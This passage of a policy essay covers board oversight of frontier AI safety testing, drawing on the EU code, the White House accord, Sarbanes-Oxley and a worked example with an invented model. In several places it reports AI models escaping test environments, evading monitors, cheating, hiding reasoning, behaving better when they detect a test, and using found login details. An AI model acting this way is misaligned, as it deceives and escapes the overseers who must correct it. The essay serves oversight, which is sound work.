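- **Assurance** goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's processes and safeguards are adequate.

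This closely follows the three lines model and is far more specific than SB 53's line about governance practices. The ban on combining the risk officer's job with research or product development is particularly useful to directors because it gives them an executive with less reason to defend a launch, though that executive may still answer to the chief executive.

The code gives directors assurance about processes, not individual test results, and sets no interval for these reports. Companies must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident, and must record every failure to follow them. That record would be valuable to a board, but the code suggests board approval of the assessment only for smaller companies.

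The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is entitled to much more. Companies that sign the code must give it a detailed report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they must tell the office within five days of learning of its involvement. The office could therefore learn of an incident before the company's own directors do. A company could prevent this with a rule that anything sent to the AI Office also goes to the board's safety committee on the same day.

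Companies can also limit the board's involvement by assigning oversight to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)". Google might point to its internal councils, but company leaders run them, and the Commission would have to judge whether they are independent enough. A company with several boards can also choose which one to use. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI relies on the board of its Irish subsidiary for EU purposes, which may satisfy the code without giving the nonprofit's safety committee any more information.

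Two of the code's less noticed measures could help directors ask questions. Boards and executives must oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, which gives directors a reason to ask if a test team had enough time. Companies must also promote a healthy attitude to risk. Samwald and colleagues list possible signs of one, including anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and a board can read the results without learning who said what.

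Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The Commission couldn't enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than in California. The Commission can now ask a signatory which committee oversees systemic risk and what that committee has received. Following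 the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that departs from it can argue that its own arrangement works just as well.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine linked the accord to a series of cases in which companies' models got into outside systems during tests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

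The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
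4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer provides for more reporting to directors than either SB 53 or the EU code does. The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The chief executive isn't among the listed senders, but nothing in the wording prevents him or her from editing a report before the committee sees it. Because the controls apply during training, the reports should also cover models that the company never releases, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

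The accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
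| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last commitment is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The wording may be cautious partly because only directors, not the executives who signed the accord, can create a board committee.

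The timetable also leaves the committee with little to review. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month before the committee meets, and the standards for the controls may have only just been written by then. The first meeting will probably deal with plans. Directors would learn much more from a second meeting, held after an auditor has tested something, but the companies haven't set a date for one.

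Critics' main objection is that nobody can enforce the accord. The National Law Review noted that it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The document also doesn't specify how the board committee should work, or what it must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee could meet once a year, receive an alarming report and take no action without clearly breaking the agreement.

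The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that agrees to examine only a narrow set of controls, perhaps ones it helped to design, and then issues a favourable report. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

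The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than rules on how to build a model, because the technology changes so fast. That is a good reason to leave testing methods open, but the signatories could already have specified how often the board committee meets. They accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

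Companies that mean to keep the promise could make it binding without waiting for Congress by copying the fourth layer into the frameworks they publish under SB 53. They would then have to comply, and California could penalise them for failing to. A developer that announces a board committee in Washington but leaves it out of its California framework keeps the option to drop it quietly. OpenAI has already accepted legal duties toward its safety committee in its agreement with California's attorney general.

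### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for accounts

The accord's four layers resemble the system American companies already use for their finances. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

Both cases depended partly on whom a worried employee could tell. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. Lay passed her concerns to a law firm that had worked on some of the deals she was worried about, and the firm advised against a full investigation. Enron went bankrupt that December. At WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found suspicious entries in 2002. Her boss, the finance chief, asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper went to the chair of the board's audit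 committee instead, and within two weeks the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion.

The Act made Cooper's route to the board a legal requirement. A listed company's audit committee, whose members must all be independent, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The auditor must tell the committee about important accounting choices, the alternatives discussed with management and which one the auditor preferred, so directors hear about a disagreement even if management's view prevailed.

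Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committee to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. SB 53 lets the company design its own reporting channel, so management can decide who opens the reports. But SB 53 sets a minimum frequency for telling directors about reports and addresses reports that accuse an officer, while Sarbanes-Oxley leaves both matters to the committee.

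Every quarter, the chief executive and the finance chief must also personally certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any significant weakness in the company's financial controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who hides such a problem has to sign a false statement, which is much riskier than leaving the problem out of a presentation. No AI rule requires a chief executive to certify that directors have seen the important safety results.

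An older law requires an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act to make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and executives don't respond properly, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must go to the SEC. The White House accord has no equivalent step when a committee ignores an evaluator's warning.

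Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are listed and already have to follow these rules. But the complaint procedure is for accounting, so it doesn't cover a safety researcher's report unless the problem also affects what the company tells investors. The companies' boards could extend the procedure to safety evaluations without a change in the law.

### What two decades of accounting rules suggest

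Complaints that reach the company can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied hotline records from American listed companies and found that those with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Companies with many reports may already have been better run, so the hotline didn't necessarily cause the difference. Even so, a safety committee that receives no reports under SB 53 shouldn't take this as proof that nothing is wrong.

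Independent auditors also need oversight. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. In 2023 it found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits it examined. That figure overstates how common the problem was, because inspectors deliberately picked many of the riskier audits. Still, these were established firms working to detailed standards on a subject far better understood than AI safety. Evaluators at AI developers have no inspectors and few common standards, so boards should expect the quality of their reports to vary at least as much.

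The rules on documenting and testing financial controls cost companies far more than the SEC had predicted, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the outside audit of those controls. The rules on whom an auditor answers to cost much less, so AI developers could adopt similar ones first.

A board can have every required committee and reporting channel and still not receive crucial information. The American bank Wells Fargo had an audit committee, a risk committee, internal auditors and an ethics hotline while its staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2015, managers told directors that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees over the practice. The directors learned the true total, about 5,300 over several years, only from the bank's settlements with regulators in September 2016, according to an inquiry by the independent directors. The law gave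 the board channels for receiving information, but it didn't require managers to add up the dismissals and report the total.

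## What a report to the board on safety tests should contain

Wells Fargo's directors were late to learn the true number of dismissals, partly because nobody had to send them a total. An AI company's board can avoid a similar problem by writing down which events managers must report, how soon, who writes the report and what evidence it must include. Researchers have proposed parts of such a rule, mostly for reports to regulators.

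### Triggers and deadlines

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that serious or unresolved findings by outside evaluators go to the board or a similar body. It does not specify which findings count as serious. Without criteria, the executive who first receives a finding decides whether it is serious and, according to the paper, may have reasons to play it down.

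In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that developers send regulators an updated report within 14 days if a model used inside the company becomes more able, more inclined or better placed to cause harm. A serious, unforeseen incident would also require an updated report. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled audits after similar events and when a company releases a model without a required safety sign-off.

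A rule for reporting models that nearly cross a threshold needs to define "nearly" with a number, or managers will argue about what it means. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of 40 hacking tasks, and a model solves 18, or 45%. With so few tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. A workable rule is to tell directors about any result whose plausible range includes the threshold.

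A company can report to its directors sooner than to a government, because directors can work with an unfinished account and ask questions. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants developers to tell the US government about material changes in their automated AI research within four business days. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, that bill allows 72 hours for reporting incidents to the government, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after discovering that its agents had taken over an internal service, so a report made within 72 hours could still have come after the restart.

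The rules below adapt these ideas for a board's safety committee. The combination and all the deadlines are a synthesis, not an existing standard.

| Event | When the committee must hear | Where the trigger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its test environment or takes control of a system without permission | Within 24 hours, and before the test restarts | Delaney and colleagues, who cover serious incidents generally |
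| A model crosses a threshold, or staff can't rule out that it has | Within 72 hours, and before any decision on wider use | Gomez and colleagues for crossings; synthesis for the rest |
| Staff skip, shorten or change a required test | Before anyone relies on the result | Synthesis |
| A manager waives a safeguard or a sign-off | Before the waiver starts, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Gomez and colleagues for sign-offs; synthesis for safeguards |
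| A member of the safety or test team objects in writing to a decision | Before the decision, in that person's own words | Synthesis |
| None of these | Every quarter | Delaney and colleagues |

The deadline for reporting to the board should run from when staff first see the evidence, because confirming it can take weeks. Deadlines tied to a decision are the most useful. If a report is due within 14 days, a company in a hurry can release the model before the board receives the report, which a requirement to report before release would prevent.

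The rule on dissent is there so that a board doesn't have to learn of staff objections from a news site. In late 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. It isn't known whether they had told any director.

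### Authors and evidence

The person who ran the tests should write the report, and the head of safety should sign it. Management can add its recommendation and its disagreements on a separate page, but shouldn't edit the report. Directors then see both the finding and the argument for going ahead, and know who is responsible for each.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. Someone outside the project should write this part for the board, since people who have spent months on a model tend to choose objections they can answer. Delaney and colleagues also ask developers to explain why they left out any evidence, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap. Their example is METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

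Directors also need the right to see the underlying records, including the test instructions, the scoring rules and the transcripts of what the model did. They will seldom use it, but managers are less likely to slant a summary if they know directors can check it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give outside evaluators any further information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the company must share with them. The same rule would suit directors and their expert advisers.

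If security rules keep some records closed, the report should state how this weakens its conclusion. Gomez and colleagues describe a review in which METR examined OpenAI's method for testing whether attackers could retrain one of its models to be dangerous. METR could judge whether the method was adequate, but it had no direct access to the model and did not check the results. A director who heard only that "METR reviewed the tests" might think it had checked the results too.

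### The register of tests

A register lists every test that staff planned, ran, changed or dropped, with one line for each, so directors can see what the summary leaves out. A longer summary would only tell them more about the tests that someone chose to include. Judging by Dye's model of withheld information, an executive can hide a bad result much less easily once the board knows the test took place. A register of sixty tests fits on two or three pages, which a director can read in a few minutes.

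For each test, the report should give its purpose, its date, the number of runs, what happened to it and why. It should also record the pass mark, the scoring method and the date staff set them, because a team that sees a disappointing score can otherwise decide afterward that the pass mark was too strict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

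*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes advance registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety effect. A board that receives a score without the scoring rule may therefore be seeing a result that depends on a method chosen after the test.

A register that the test team fills in from memory will have gaps, but the company's safety framework can supply many of the entries automatically. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for light testing each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before staff give the model new tools or open it to new teams. Each of these events would create an entry, which stays blank if nobody runs the test. Internal auditors could also compare the register with records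 of computer use, where a large test leaves traces.

Informal testing is harder to record. Researchers try things out on a model all day, and they would soon ignore a rule that made them register every attempt. But if they can try a test privately first, they can register only the ones they expect the model to pass. A reasonable compromise is to log all runs automatically and require a register entry for any test that resembles one used in a decision.

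### Reading a clean result

Suppose testers put a model into 300 situations designed to induce it to break a rule, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A higher failure rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After a test with no failures, the rule of three approximates the upper bound on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of runs. For 300 runs, the bound is 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million similar uses. The model may never fail, but the test can't distinguish that from a failure rate just under 1%. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, testers would need three million runs without a failure.

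Low but nonzero failure rates also matter. Gray Swan, a security company, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's warning that agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. At that rate, a million opportunities would produce 8,000 cases of cheating.

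The rule of three holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is seldom true of tests on AI models. The 300 runs might be ten scenarios repeated 30 times each. If each scenario always turns out the same way, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. If the software that scores the runs misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

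Users also don't choose their requests at random. An attacker who tries 100 times against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the method. Ordinary customers connect a model to tools and give it long tasks that no tester thought of.

Selective reporting can make an unsafe model look safe. A model that fails in 0.5% of runs has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If staff run five such batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 72%. Directors who see only that batch will calculate an invalid upper bound on the failure rate, and they could learn about the other four only from the register.

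### Limits that directors must know about

Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a model has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. A report should therefore explain how hard the testers tried, including how much time, money and expert help they had. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies models' abilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

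The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a good example of such an explanation in December 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken into its hardened practice network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI disclosed two facts that made the attack easier. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also noted that better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved their results. A board needs both kinds of caveat, because management will tend to remember the ones that favour its plans.

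Models also increasingly recognise tests, and the effect on their behaviour is hard to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured whether they respected warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Merely telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference. The researchers could only roughly match the test situations to real ones.

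*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. The model cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Together, the two studies suggest that directors can't simply mark a score down for test awareness. They need to know how often the model mentioned a test, what it thought the test measured, and how it behaves in real use.

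Testers can learn some of this by reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but that source is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let AISI monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

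AISI also told models to escape from a weak simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An executive could truthfully give a board either number, so the report should include both. It should also disclose that AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

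### One model, two reports

Heron-3 is an invented model that a company wants to release on May 14. Its directors might receive this summary:

> Heron-3 passed every safety test that staff completed. It scored below the company's threshold for hacking ability and took no unauthorised action in 300 test runs. Outside experts examined the model and reported no serious concerns. All planned safeguards will be active at launch. Management recommends release on May 14.

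Every sentence is true, and a director who read only this would have little reason to vote against the release. A one-page report that followed the rules above would look like this:

| Subject | What the report tells the directors |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release Heron-3 to all customers on May 14 |
| Author | The head of testing; management's comments are on a separate page |
| Hacking ability | Solved 18 of 40 tasks (45%, plausible range 31–60%); the threshold is 50%, so staff can't rule out a crossing |
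| Unauthorised actions | None in 300 runs, 30 in each of ten scenarios; the upper bound is 1% if the runs are independent, but could be as high as 26% |
| Test awareness | The model mentioned a possible test in 210 of the 300 runs; the other 90 alone give an upper bound of about 3% |
| Register | 26 tests planned: 21 completed, 2 shortened, 3 dropped |
| Most important dropped test | Long tasks without supervision; the test environment broke down after 8 of 100 runs, and in 2 of the 8 Heron-3 used login details it had found on another machine |
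| Pass mark for that test, fixed in March | No more than one such case in 100 runs |
| Outside evaluators | Had 6 of the 15 working days agreed and didn't test long tasks |
| Safeguards waived | One research team used the model without monitoring for nine days in April |
| Dissent | Two of the seven testers oppose release until staff repeat the dropped test; their statement is attached |
| Best argument against release | Many customers will give Heron-3 long tasks, and the only evidence on these is bad |
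| Time needed to repeat the test | Three weeks |

The summary could leave out the login details because the test never finished, so nobody recorded a failure. But the two cases in eight runs already exceeded the limit set for all hundred. The fuller report supports delaying the release by three weeks, or releasing a version that can't work for long without supervision. Directors could still approve the original plan, for example if an engineer showed them that the model got the login details because the test environment was broken, but they would then know what risk they were accepting.

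The committee should already know most of this by May. Under the rules on triggers, it would have heard about the hacking score within 72 hours and about the gap in monitoring before the gap began.

### Objections

Directors could receive more notices than they can read. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got around monitors and safeguards, most of them from internal testing. The committee should therefore get immediate notice only of the events in the table, and the quarterly report should give counts of the rest. Staff who sort the cases can misjudge them, as OpenAI's staff did when they first found the agents' message board and didn't see its importance. Directors can have an expert check a random sample of 20 cases that staff rated as minor. If staff have misjudged a tenth of these cases,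 the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. If they have misjudged one in a thousand, the chance is only 2%, so sampling can expose careless sorting but will probably miss a single case that could lead to disaster.

Many directors have no technical training and may not know what to do with a plausible range or an upper bound. But they can understand much of the Heron-3 report without training, and anyone can ask why staff dropped a test or why two testers object. Expertise doesn't guarantee good oversight either. The directors of the drug company Clovis included a specialist in clinical trials and still allegedly let unconfirmed figures pass. Training matters more when directors have to judge whether an omission is important. An untrained director can't tell whether a dropped test duplicated another or covered the main danger, and so depends on an adviser, who could become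 the board's new single source of information.

Giving more people more detail makes leaks more likely. The one-page report can leave out anything that would help an attacker, such as how a model got past a safeguard, and directors can read the records in a secure room. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend putting information about threats from insiders in a separate confidential annex. But even from the short version, a competitor would learn when a model is due and a hacker would learn which protections the company has waived. Busy directors will also read the records less often if they must travel to see them.

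Company lawyers may object most strongly to putting the report in writing, because shareholders who inspect the board's papers could use a list of dropped tests to start building a lawsuit. The best reply is that detailed papers helped Boeing's directors in court, while the lack of a record in the minutes hurt Blue Bell's. This reply holds for directors who respond sensibly to what they read, but those who see a clear warning and do nothing are in more danger than if nobody had told them. The lawyers' advice can therefore be sound for individual directors and bad for everyone else. Sending the report through lawyers to keep it confidential wouldn't solve the problem, because the lawyers would then decide what it contains.

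Staff who expect a judge to read their words may also write to protect themselves. They might add "we cannot exclude serious risk" to every report until directors stop noticing it, or share their real opinions only in conversation. Fixed entries help, because it is harder to be evasive about the number of test runs or the date a pass mark was set than about "overall confidence". Directors can also question the testers in person. Neither measure helps if a researcher expects a bad result and so never proposes the test. A framework that requires tests at set points reduces this problem for familiar dangers, but not for a danger that only the researcher has thought of.
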